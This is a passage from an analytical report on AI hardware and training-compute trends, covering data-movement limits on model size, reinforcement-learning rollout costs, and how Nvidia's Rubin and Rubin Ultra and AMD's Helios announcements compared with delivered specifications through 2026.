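| H100, scale-up domain of unlimited size | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both changes | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The newer H100 has a lower limit than the A100, which Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* attributes to its memory and links improving less than its arithmetic speed. An unlimited domain raises the H100's limit ten- to twentyfold but does little for runs below the limit, because they already use the chips well.

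Beyond this limit, developers could still train larger models by accepting lower utilisation. A harder limit comes from the fixed delay in each exchange, which no number of extra chips can shorten:

largest model = training time × batch size ÷ (80 × layers × delay)

The 80 is the product of 20 training tokens per parameter and four multiplications per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For a three-month training run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

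Both limits depend heavily on batch size. Developers cannot enlarge batches indefinitely, because beyond a critical size additional tokens barely improve each update to the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this critical size grows slowly with the model. A less cautious rule, published days before their paper, raises the H100's limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰, and one based on DeepSeek's experiments raises it to 3 × 10³³. Training methods that make larger batches useful could therefore raise the limits far more than better links could.

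### What 72-chip racks do to the limit

A 2024 projection had training runs reaching the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ operations in about three years. The largest run with a known estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, or one-fortieth of the limit. By Nesov's estimates, training runs will reach the limit in 2028, but few developers will be training their largest models on H100s by then.

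The paper also contains a simpler formula that can be applied to newer hardware. If the model and the batch stay the same, it reduces to

limit ∝ (n × S² × B ÷ A²)²

where n is the number of chips in a domain, S the speed of each chip's link to the slower network outside it, B its memory bandwidth and A its arithmetic speed. For H100 servers, the formula gives the same 2 × 10²⁸ as the simulator.

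Blackwell has about 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, but in the first version the link to the outside network stayed at 50 GB per second. In eight-chip servers, this lowers the limit to about 3 × 10²⁷, less than the 6 × 10²⁷ that Nesov expects for the largest run of 2027. A 72-chip rack has nine times as many chips, and the limit grows with the square of that number, so it is 81 times as high, or about 2 × 10²⁹. If compute grows as Nesov expects, no run would reach that before 2031.

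For training, the larger domain mostly kept the limit from falling. Without it, Blackwell's faster arithmetic would have lowered the limit so far that the next few runs could reach it. The exact figures are unreliable because the formula raises some inputs to the fourth power, so doubling S multiplies the limit by 16. The formula is also based on an ordinary model and batches of 4 million tokens.

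According to the formula, if arithmetic speed grows 1.6-fold a year and nothing else improves, the limit falls by a factor of 6.6 every year. If memory bandwidth and the outside network also grow 1.6-fold a year, the limit rises about 2.6-fold a year. Ever larger runs on faster chips therefore require continued growth in bandwidth, even though that growth adds little to the speed of any run today.

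### Where the growth comes from

The 2.5-fold annual growth figure for the computing power of newly sold chips measures only peak arithmetic, so better memory cannot contribute to it directly. Epoch AI estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a pause between chip generations, since the data end before Nvidia recorded any sales of Rubin.

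Other data separate growth in the number of chips from growth in their speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems and measures growth among those that ranked in the world's top ten when they started running. Epoch AI did a similar breakdown for the largest training runs, where total compute also depends on how long the run lasts.

| Growth per year | Number of chips | Speed per chip | Duration | Total |
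|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.6× | – | 2.5× |
| Largest training runs, since 2018 | 1.7× | 1.4× | 1.5× | 4.2× |

The three annual growth factors for training runs multiply to only about 3.6, because different models are missing data for different factors. Among models with data for all three, the product grows 4.3-fold a year, close to the directly measured growth in the total.

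Epoch AI also checked utilisation, where a gain from better memory or interconnect would appear. Utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 1.2, which would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute. Only 22 models had usable figures, so even this small increase is uncertain, and software may have caused some of it.

Utilisation in large pretraining runs is often estimated at around 40%, so in practice it can at most double. A doubling spread over ten years would raise training compute by about 7% a year, while training compute has been growing more than fourfold a year.

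The size of the largest training runs has depended more on how many chips developers were willing to commit than on the last few percentage points of utilisation. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the computing power that the largest training runs needed, even at 40% utilisation, though companies also need those chips for experiments and for serving customers.

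This breakdown understates what memory and links contribute. It counts the whole gain from a faster chip as "speed per chip", although utilisation would have fallen if memory and links had not improved too. Their main effect was to let developers use the faster arithmetic, and a table of growth rates doesn't show the drop in utilisation that they prevented.

Of the sources of past growth in training compute, longer training runs are the most likely to end soon. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and expects the largest ones to reach that length around 2027. Without the 1.5-fold annual growth in duration, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold a year. Higher utilisation could not make up the difference for long, since growing 1.5-fold a year would take it from 40% to 90% in two years.

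More chips could make up part of it. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. That is faster than the trend Pilz and colleagues found, but over a much shorter period.

### Generating text for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers call each attempt at a task a rollout. The training chips then adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the model changes with every update, so developers have to keep generating new rollouts. Pretraining, by contrast, can use a fixed collection of text.

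Rollouts take up most of the training time when the answers are long. Measurements of this appear in *History Rhymes* (2025), which covers models for mathematics and code; *SortedRL* (2026), which proposes a better way to schedule rollouts; and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two small reasoning models for Cantonese.

| Source | Maximum output, in tokens | Share spent on rollouts |
|---|---|---|
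| *History Rhymes*, mathematics | 16,000 | 91% of time |
| *History Rhymes*, code | 16,000 | 84% of time |
| *History Rhymes*, longer outputs | 32,000 or more | over 95% of time |
| *SortedRL* | 16,000 | up to 70% of computing resources |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 8B model | 16,384 | 81% of time |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30B model | 16,384 | 87% of time |

The Cantonese models also had a less demanding first stage of reinforcement learning, in which rollouts took 37% of the time for the 8B model and 23% for the 30B model. The share of time spent on rollouts depends on the task and rises with the length of the answers.

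Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, while learning from it takes six, so rollouts account for only a quarter of the operations if the model learns once from every token it generates. They take most of the training time because decode uses the chips poorly. Both *History Rhymes* and *SortedRL* identify memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation, so better inference hardware should speed up this part of training.

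The most detailed accounts come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the developers used 20 eight-chip H100 servers to generate rollouts and eight others to learn from them. The learning chips still spent 75% of their time waiting. The developers estimate that generation used 14 times as much compute as learning for the 7B model and five times as much for the 32B model, though the same calculation gives ten for the 32B model.

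Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that rollouts used 87% of the energy in the 32B reasoning model's final training stages. But those stages took only about 8% of the final run's chip-hours, and pretraining took most of the rest. Rollouts therefore accounted for only about 5% of the run's total energy.

Olmo 3's developers also used inference to write synthetic training data. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this caused 675 tonnes of CO₂ emissions, slightly more than all the final training runs combined. Counting only reinforcement learning therefore misses some of the benefit of better inference hardware.

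### How much faster generation could add

The leading companies probably spend a larger share on reinforcement learning than Olmo 3's developers did, but they do not publish the figure. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis still considered spending on reinforcement learning generally small next to pretraining, but it later described companies as intensely focused on increasing it. OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training.

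In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share rises from about 20% of compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Extrapolating that to models a thousand times larger would be risky. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model and finds that the best share rises and then falls as the budget grows, with pretraining always receiving the most.

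Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of chip time than of operations because its utilisation is lower. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning that made up 28% of the operations would take 44% of the chip time.

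The table shows how much more training the same peak compute could do if rollouts became faster. It assumes that rollouts take 85% of the time spent on reinforcement learning. The middle column uses a 3.2-fold speed-up, the GB300's advantage over the H200 in inference capacity per unit of peak 8-bit compute.

| Reinforcement learning's share of chip time | Gain if rollouts are 3.2 times as fast | Gain if rollouts take no time |
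|---|---|---|
| 8% (Olmo 3 32B) | 1.05× | 1.07× |
| 25% | 1.17× | 1.27× |
| 44% | 1.35× | 1.60× |
| 80% | 1.88× | 3.13× |

At a share of 44%, the move to Blackwell would raise usable training compute by about a third. The largest runs have been growing 4.2-fold a year, so that increase equals about two and a half months of growth. The gain becomes large only if reinforcement learning takes up most of the chip time.

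The gain would also have to recur to count as a trend. By Epoch AI's index, inference capacity per unit of peak 8-bit compute falls again with Rubin, so the move to Rubin could reverse part of the gain. The index is an imperfect guide here because it assumes requests with 262,000 tokens in the cache, while Olmo 3's rollouts averaged just over 10,000. Training on long agent tasks would be closer to the index's assumption.

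Some of the waiting is not caused by a shortage of memory. Under the simplest schedule, learning cannot begin until the longest rollout in a batch is finished. In one step that *History Rhymes* examines, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. The 30B Cantonese model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. Faster memory speeds up these long rollouts, but more memory does little for them because few requests are left to fill it.

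Software can reduce the waste without new chips. Olmo 3's developers started new rollouts as soon as others finished, which Morrison and colleagues estimate avoided wasting 54% of computing time. Developers can also give more chips to rollouts than to learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes runs with 16 chips for rollouts and eight for learning. These changes would also raise utilisation on old hardware, leaving less room for new hardware to improve it.

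### From cheaper inference to more chips

Better inference hardware can also raise training compute by freeing chips for training. Suppose a company uses half of its computing power to serve customers, and its inference capacity per unit of peak compute rises 1.8-fold, as it did worldwide in the year to mid-2026. It could then handle the same customer demand with 28% of its computing power and have 72% left for research and training, 1.44 times as much as before.

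More memory and bandwidth free chips for training only if customer demand stays the same, and demand has grown very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company growing at that rate will probably use most of the freed chips to serve new customers. Training then benefits through the revenue those customers bring.

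Revenue buys a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

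It is much harder to say how much of this revenue is due to better memory and interconnect. Cheaper inference makes long agent tasks affordable, but customers also pay because the models have improved. No one can observe how much Anthropic would have sold using Hopper servers, so there is no figure for the effect on revenue comparable to the 1.1-fold growth in utilisation.

Extra revenue also does less to raise the world's total training compute when chips are scarce. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in 2026. With supply this tight, a company that spends more increases its own training compute mostly by taking chips from other buyers, and the world's total grows only as fast as factories can deliver chips.

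The leading companies still have room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

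After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Cheaper inference could contribute to that growth, but the industry would then have to spend the money on new memory and chip factories, which take years to build.

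## How to assess announced hardware against the trend

Chips also take years to develop, so forecasts for 2027 and 2028 have to rely on hardware that no one can buy yet. In March 2025, Nvidia said a Rubin Ultra rack, planned for the second half of 2027, would have 14 times the performance of a GB300 rack. It announced both racks in the same keynote, so the announcement dates can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

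Six steps make such a claim comparable with the trends in memory, links and arithmetic:

1. Put both machines in the same units. Count either packages or dies, use one number format, compare dense arithmetic with dense, and count links in either one direction or both.
2. Compare them per chip, per watt and per dollar, because a rack can be any size.
3. Convert the gain into a yearly rate, using the dates when the products shipped in volume.
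4. Compare growth in memory, bandwidth and link speed with growth in arithmetic.
5. Ask which of these limits the workload in question.
6. Allow for delays, for changes before delivery, and for the years it takes to replace an installed base.

### What the factor of 14 contains

Nvidia called the Rubin Ultra rack NVL576. Until then, the number in a rack's name had counted packages. Jensen Huang apologised on stage for switching to dies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*. Nvidia went back to counting packages in late December 2025, as Chu and colleagues note, so two names now have two meanings each:

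| Name | Meaning in March 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | one rack, 72 Rubin packages with two dies each | one rack, 144 Rubin Ultra packages |
| NVL576 | one rack, 144 Rubin Ultra packages with four dies each | eight racks, 72 Rubin Ultra packages in each |

A GB300 rack has 144 dies, and the Rubin Ultra rack announced in March 2025 had 576. The fourfold increase in dies accounts for most of the 14-fold gain per rack, which leaves a 3.5-fold gain per die.

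Some of the remaining gain comes from comparing sparse arithmetic with dense. Nvidia's figure for Rubin Ultra is 100 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second per package, or 25 quadrillion per die. Its figure for the ordinary Rubin is also 25 quadrillion per die, but Nvidia now labels that figure as sparse, meaning the chip reaches it only by skipping zeros in the data. Rubin's dense figure is 17.5 quadrillion per die, compared with 7.5 quadrillion for the GB300. If Rubin Ultra has the same ratio of sparse to dense speed, its dense speed per die is 2.3 times the GB300's. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the sparse speed will be of much use.

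The gain per watt is similar. HotHardware reports that the rack uses 600 kW. That is roughly four times the power of a GB300 rack, which uses somewhat more than the 120 kW or so of the first Blackwell racks.

The GB300 shipped in 2025, so a 2.3-fold gain by late 2027 is growth of about 1.5-fold a year, slightly below the 1.6-fold trend in chips' arithmetic speed. If the product were delayed to 2028, growth would be 1.3-fold a year. The rest of the 14-fold gain comes from a larger rack, more power and a generous way of counting operations.

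On paper, Rubin Ultra's dies were no faster than Rubin's but had more memory. The planned 1,024 GB per package works out to 256 GB per die, compared with 144 GB for both the GB300 and Rubin. Memory per unit of arithmetic would therefore have risen by 78% from Rubin to Rubin Ultra. This was the best evidence on Nvidia's roadmap that memory capacity would keep growing.

Bandwidth figures from the same keynote are easy to misread. Nvidia's figure of 13 TB per second for Rubin is for one package, but HotHardware took it for the whole rack. For Rubin Ultra, Nvidia gave a rack total, which Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra With Next-Gen Vera CPUs* lists as both 4,600 PB and 4.6 PB per second. Only the smaller number is possible. Across the rack's 144 packages, it works out to 32 TB per second per package, or 8 TB per second per die.

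### How Rubin's specification changed

Rubin has already been delivered, so its history shows how much a specification can change after it is announced. The table lists the memory bandwidth of one package, with dates from TechRadar. The last column gives the speed that each of the 16,384 data wires in Rubin's eight memory stacks must reach to provide that bandwidth.

| Date | Bandwidth per package | Required speed per wire |
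|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 TB/s | 6.3 Gbit/s |
| September 2025 | 20.5 TB/s | 10.0 Gbit/s |
| January 2026 | 22 TB/s | 10.7 Gbit/s |
| September 2026 | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gbit/s |

The industry standard for HBM4, published in April 2025, specifies up to 8 gigabits per second. Rubin's first target was well below that, but its January 2026 target was 34% above it. When a chip is announced, dividing its target speed by the standard's maximum gives an early sign of whether the target is at risk.

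Analysts also gave warnings that proved largely right. TrendForce warned in September 2025 that Nvidia might abandon the faster memory or sell different versions of the product. In February 2026 Chu and colleagues expected the first shipments to have bandwidth closer to 20 TB per second. Nvidia lowered the bandwidth figure on its product page between 1 and 11 September 2026 without an announcement, and nobody reported the change for about six weeks.

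Nvidia cut the bandwidth of its eight-chip Rubin board by 26%, compared with 13% for the rack version, and reduced the board's memory from 2.3 to 2 TB. It also lowered the rack's link speed from 3.6 to 3 TB per second per package. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had decided to halve the memory attached to the CPUs, which would leave about 27 TB per rack, but Nvidia's page still lists up to 54 TB.

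The rack's announced arithmetic speed hardly changed. Nvidia announced 3.6 quintillion sparse 4-bit operations per second in 2025 and lists the same number now, while the 8-bit figure rose from 1.2 to 1.26 quintillion. In this generation, the unreliable figures were those for memory and links, which are the ones that matter for the dispute about memory growth.

The growth rate depends on which bandwidth figure a forecaster uses. Blackwell first shipped in late 2024 and Rubin about 21 months later. Over that period, the three main figures for Rubin imply these yearly rates:

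- 13 TB/s: 1.32-fold
- 22 TB/s: 1.78-fold
- 19.2 TB/s: 1.65-fold

The rates are 1.40, 1.60 and 1.55 when measured from the H100 in 2022, two generations back. Their spread is less than half the spread measured from one generation back.

Nvidia kept its claim of a tenfold gain per megawatt after lowering the specification and, according to TechRadar, has not said whether it recalculated the figure with the lower bandwidth. Nvidia also projects on its product page that Rubin can train a model with 10 trillion parameters using a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200. Even if accurate, this projection is weak evidence about memory, because Rubin's dense 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200's, so in those formats memory, links and software together would have to add only about 14%.

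### Rubin per package, per watt and per dollar

The next table compares Rubin with the GB300. The power figures cover only the packages. Rubin's package draws 1,800 or 2,300 watts, depending on the setting. For the GB300, the calculation uses 1,400 watts, the top of the range that Chu and colleagues give for Blackwell. The cost figures use SemiAnalysis's estimates for owning and running each chip, which are $3.57 an hour for Rubin and $2.36 for the GB300.

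| Measure | Gain per package | Gain per watt | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 1.0× | 0.6–0.8× | 0.7× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× | 1.5–1.9× | 1.6× |
| Link speed | 1.7× | 1.0–1.3× | 1.1× |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.6× | 1.0–1.2× | 1.1× |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 3.5× | 2.1–2.7× | 2.3× |
| 4-bit arithmetic, dense | 2.3× | 1.4–1.8× | 1.5× |

The higher per-watt gains are somewhat optimistic for arithmetic, because a chip on the low-power setting does not reach its full speed.

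A buyer gets more bandwidth but about a third less memory per dollar. In 8-bit prefill or pretraining, where arithmetic is the limit, Rubin can be up to 3.5 times as fast per package. In decode with full memory, it is closer to 2.4 times as fast. An operator who needs room for more KV caches gains nothing, because the capacity per package is the same. CoreWeave measured a twofold gain per megawatt at moderate speeds, which is near the upper end of the table's range for bandwidth per watt.

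Rubin will take years to change the installed base. It brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, just under a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. Observer reports that Nvidia still shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the same quarter. Customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original price. Owners have little reason to retire chips that earn more than before, so the average installed chip improves more slowly than the newest one.

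### Rubin Ultra since the announcement

Nvidia has said little about Rubin Ultra. In March 2026 it showed a tray made for Kyber, a new 144-package rack. Each package on the tray has four dies and 1 TB of memory. In July it told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact." Almost everything else about Rubin Ultra comes from analysts and the press.

One large change shows up only when the figures are converted to common units. In 2025 Nvidia announced link bandwidth of 1.5 PB per second for the whole rack, counting both directions, or about 10.4 TB per second per package. A year later Patel and colleagues listed 14.4 terabits per second per package in one direction. Dividing by eight to get bytes and doubling to count both directions gives 3.6 TB per second. If that figure is right, the planned link speed had fallen by almost two thirds, to twice that of Blackwell.

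In June 2026, press reports claimed that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die package as too hard to manufacture and would use two dies instead. Nvidia had not commented by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's Kyber rack would not arrive until 2028 because its midplanes were still too difficult to manufacture. Midplanes are large circuit boards that connect the rack's GPUs to its switches, replacing the cables in today's racks. By SemiAnalysis's figures, each package needs 72 pairs of wires, so more than 10,000 pairs have to pass through the two boards, with each pair carrying 200 gigabits per second in both directions. SemiAnalysis also expected the new eight-rack NVL576 to be late or to ship only in small numbers, according to The News' *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly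 delayed until 2028*. Nvidia had prepared a fallback that joined two ordinary racks, but cancelled it after large cloud companies objected to its awkward layout and the work of running it.

Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, describes Nvidia's reply as a denial, but Tom's Hardware points out that the company did not say whether the delay was real. A roadmap can be intact, in that every product is still on it, even if one arrives later. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, cites suppliers in Taiwan who expected little effect on Nvidia's chips. They could be right even if the rack is late, since Rubin Ultra can also go into the existing 72-package design.

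All these articles rely on SemiAnalysis for the delay, so having several of them adds little evidence. The reports of smaller memory have broader support. TrendForce wrote in August that Nvidia was considering four kinds of memory stack and had not decided. The Information reported tests with 192 and 256 GB per package, and in September Wang reported a move towards eight-layer stacks. TrendForce and SemiAnalysis were also right in their warnings about Rubin's bandwidth, which is a reason to take their accounts of Rubin Ultra seriously.

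In November 2026, Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific computing that is due in 2028 and has more than 50,000 arithmetic cores. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) notes that today's Rubin has 28,672 cores on two dies, which suggests that Rubin HPC has four. Nvidia may therefore have postponed its four-die design rather than cancelled it. The company did not disclose the chip's memory.

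### Does Rubin Ultra continue the bandwidth trend?

The choice of memory matters more for bandwidth than for capacity. TrendForce expects 14–16 gigabits per second per wire if HBM4E passes its tests in time, and only 11–12 if Nvidia has to use improved HBM4.

The number of stacks is also uncertain, but The Information's figures fit a package with eight. Eight stacks of eight layers hold 192 GB with 3 GB memory dies like Rubin's, or 256 GB with 4 GB dies. With eight stacks, HBM4 would give Rubin Ultra a bandwidth of 22.5–24.6 TB per second, 1.17 to 1.28 times Rubin's. HBM4E would give it 28.7–32.8 TB per second, 1.5 to 1.7 times Rubin's.

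If Rubin Ultra shipped about 15 months after Rubin, bandwidth per package would grow 1.14- to 1.22-fold a year with HBM4 and 1.38- to 1.53-fold with HBM4E. It grew 1.55-fold a year from the H100 to Rubin. Rubin Ultra can roughly keep up with that trend only if HBM4E arrives on time and runs near its top speed. With either memory, capacity would fall if Nvidia used eight-layer memory stacks.

A fall in capacity would be a deliberate trade-off. TrendForce reports that Nvidia's first priority for Rubin Ultra is faster memory, followed by more GPUs, and shorter stacks let the same supply of DRAM equip more packages. One customer told The Information that memory per GPU was not a top concern. But at 192 GB per package, a 72-package rack would have 13.8 TB, the same as the first Blackwell racks in 2024.

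### The model-size limit for 2028

Smaller memory also affects Nesov's estimate of the largest model that operators could serve in 2028. That estimate was 442 trillion parameters, well above the 240 trillion that Nesov considered the best size for that year's training compute. It assumed four Kyber racks in a pipeline, with 768 GB of memory and at least 51 TB per second of bandwidth in each package.

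The pipeline formula can be rearranged to show what the limit depends on. If B is the bandwidth of a package in TB per second, M its memory in GB and n the number of packages in a domain, then before rounding

largest model, in billions of parameters = n × (75 × B − M)

The 75 is twice 37.5 milliseconds, the time one pass through the model may take at 80 tokens a second. For Rubin, 75 × B is 1,440 and M is 288, so bandwidth matters far more than capacity. More memory slightly lowers the limit, as with the GB300, because Nesov assumes operators always fill the memory.

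The table applies the formula to TrendForce's four options, with eight stacks per package, and rounds the number of domains in a pipeline down to a whole number, as in Nesov's calculation. The ranges reflect uncertainty about wire speed.

| Memory per package | Type of stack | Limit with 72 packages | Limit with 144 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 GB | HBM4, eight layers | 97–111T | 194–221T |
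| 256 GB | HBM4E, eight layers | 129–147T | 258–295T |
| 288 GB | HBM4, twelve layers | 83–104T | 166–207T |
| 384 GB | HBM4E, twelve layers | 111–138T | 221–276T |

Kyber racks could still serve the 240T model with 256 GB per package, but would fall 8–19% short with 192 GB. In 72-package racks, no option reaches much more than 60% of 240T. Nesov usually allows a year after release for operators to get hardware in large numbers, so if Kyber slips to 2028, they would not have it at that scale before 2029. The 72-package column would then be the relevant one for 2028.

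The drop from 442T comes mainly from having eight stacks instead of sixteen, which halves the bandwidth. Capacity affects the cost by changing the number of racks needed. The 240T model would need seven Kyber racks (1,008 packages) with 256 GB per package, but only three (432 packages) with 768 GB.

These limits aren't fixed, since they depend on how fast users want their tokens. Without rounding, a pipeline of 13 to 18 racks, each with 72 packages of 192 or 256 GB, could run the 240T model at roughly 40–55 tokens a second. The formula leaves out the delays between racks.

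Developers could also keep the sparsity at 8. The 2028 model would then have about 75T parameters, which fits every option in the table, but training it would be less efficient. So a weaker Rubin Ultra would make the largest models slower or more expensive to train, but developers could still build them.

### AMD's Helios

Helios is AMD's 72-chip rack and the closest competitor to Nvidia's. Its chip, the MI455X, has 432 GB of memory and 23.3 TB per second of bandwidth, up from the 19.6 that AMD first announced. AMD uses twelve memory stacks where Nvidia uses eight, so each wire has to carry only 7.6 gigabits per second, slightly less than the memory standard allows. AMD could therefore exceed its first target without the unusually fast memory that Nvidia asked for.

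When AMD launched Helios in July 2026, it claimed 6% more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's rack. The lead is now about 19%, because Nvidia lowered its figure. AMD also leads by a fifth in link speed, where the two racks used to be equal.

In November AMD added the MI450X, a version of the MI455X with 288 GB of memory and the same bandwidth and arithmetic speed, according to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти*. At 24 GB per stack, each stack probably has eight layers, compared with twelve in the MI455X. AMD has announced the kind of change that Nvidia is reportedly considering. The table shows the effect of the smaller memory, again assuming a 5 GB cache per request and memory that is always full.

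| | Rubin | MI455X | MI450X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| Link speed | 3.0 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Tokens per second per chip, 1.4 TB model | 3,580 | 4,450 | 4,350 |
| Tokens per second per chip, 10 TB model | 1,990 | 3,160 | 2,410 |

The MI450X has a third less memory than the MI455X. Its output is 2% lower for the 1.4 TB model and 24% lower for the 10 TB model. The MI455X's lead over Rubin also grows with model size, from 1.24-fold to 1.59-fold.

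AMD reports 21,333 tokens per second per chip on DeepSeek R1, 30% more than the latest published result for Rubin. AMD ran the test itself, under the rules of an MLPerf category that sets no speed requirement for individual users. The 30% lead is plausible because it is close to AMD's 21% advantage in bandwidth. But the result is weak evidence of performance on fast replies or long agent sessions, where software and network delays matter more. In July 2026 Ibarra and colleagues reported that AMD had agreed to submit Helios to InferenceX, which would allow a more even comparison.

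*AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives a price of $5–5.5 million per Helios rack, or about $69,000–76,000 per chip. The Tom's Hardware estimate of Rubin shipments implies $70,000–109,000 per GPU. If both are roughly right, Helios offers more bandwidth per dollar of purchase price than Rubin.

AMD has kept to its recent schedule. *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in July the company promised shipments by the end of September. Volume shipments of the MI455X began in the third quarter, according to *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026). The first racks were running at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle by early November. In December, AMD announced that the server maker HPE had begun shipping the racks.

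Helios gives AMD's customers the gain from a 72-chip domain, which Nvidia's customers already got with Blackwell. Its effect on the world's total AI compute will be small at first. AMD's third-quarter data-centre revenue, which includes CPUs, was $8.5 billion, about a twelfth of Nvidia's.

### Announcements and outcomes

The final table compares the main announcements with what vendors had delivered by early December 2026. For products that had not shipped, the last column gives the latest reports.

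| Announcement | What it implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin rack, March 2025 | 3.3 times a GB300 rack, in the second half of 2026 | shipped in August 2026, with 2.3 times the dense 4-bit arithmetic |
| Rubin memory bandwidth, March 2025 | 13 TB/s per package | 19.2 TB/s |
| Rubin memory bandwidth, January 2026 | 22 TB/s per package | 19.2 TB/s |
| Rubin links, March 2025 | 3.6 TB/s per package | 3.0 TB/s |
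| Rubin CPX, September 2025 | a separate chip for prefill | shelved by Nvidia in March 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra package, March 2025 | four dies and 1 TB | not shipped; press reports of two dies and of tests with 192 or 256 GB |
| Rubin Ultra links, March 2025 | about 10.4 TB/s per package | not shipped; 3.6 TB/s according to SemiAnalysis |
| Rubin Ultra rack, March 2025 | 144 packages in the second half of 2027 | not shipped; SemiAnalysis reports a delay to 2028, Nvidia calls its roadmap intact |
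| AMD MI455X, before launch | 432 GB and 19.6 TB/s, in late 2026 | 432 GB and 23.3 TB/s, in volume from the third quarter of 2026 |
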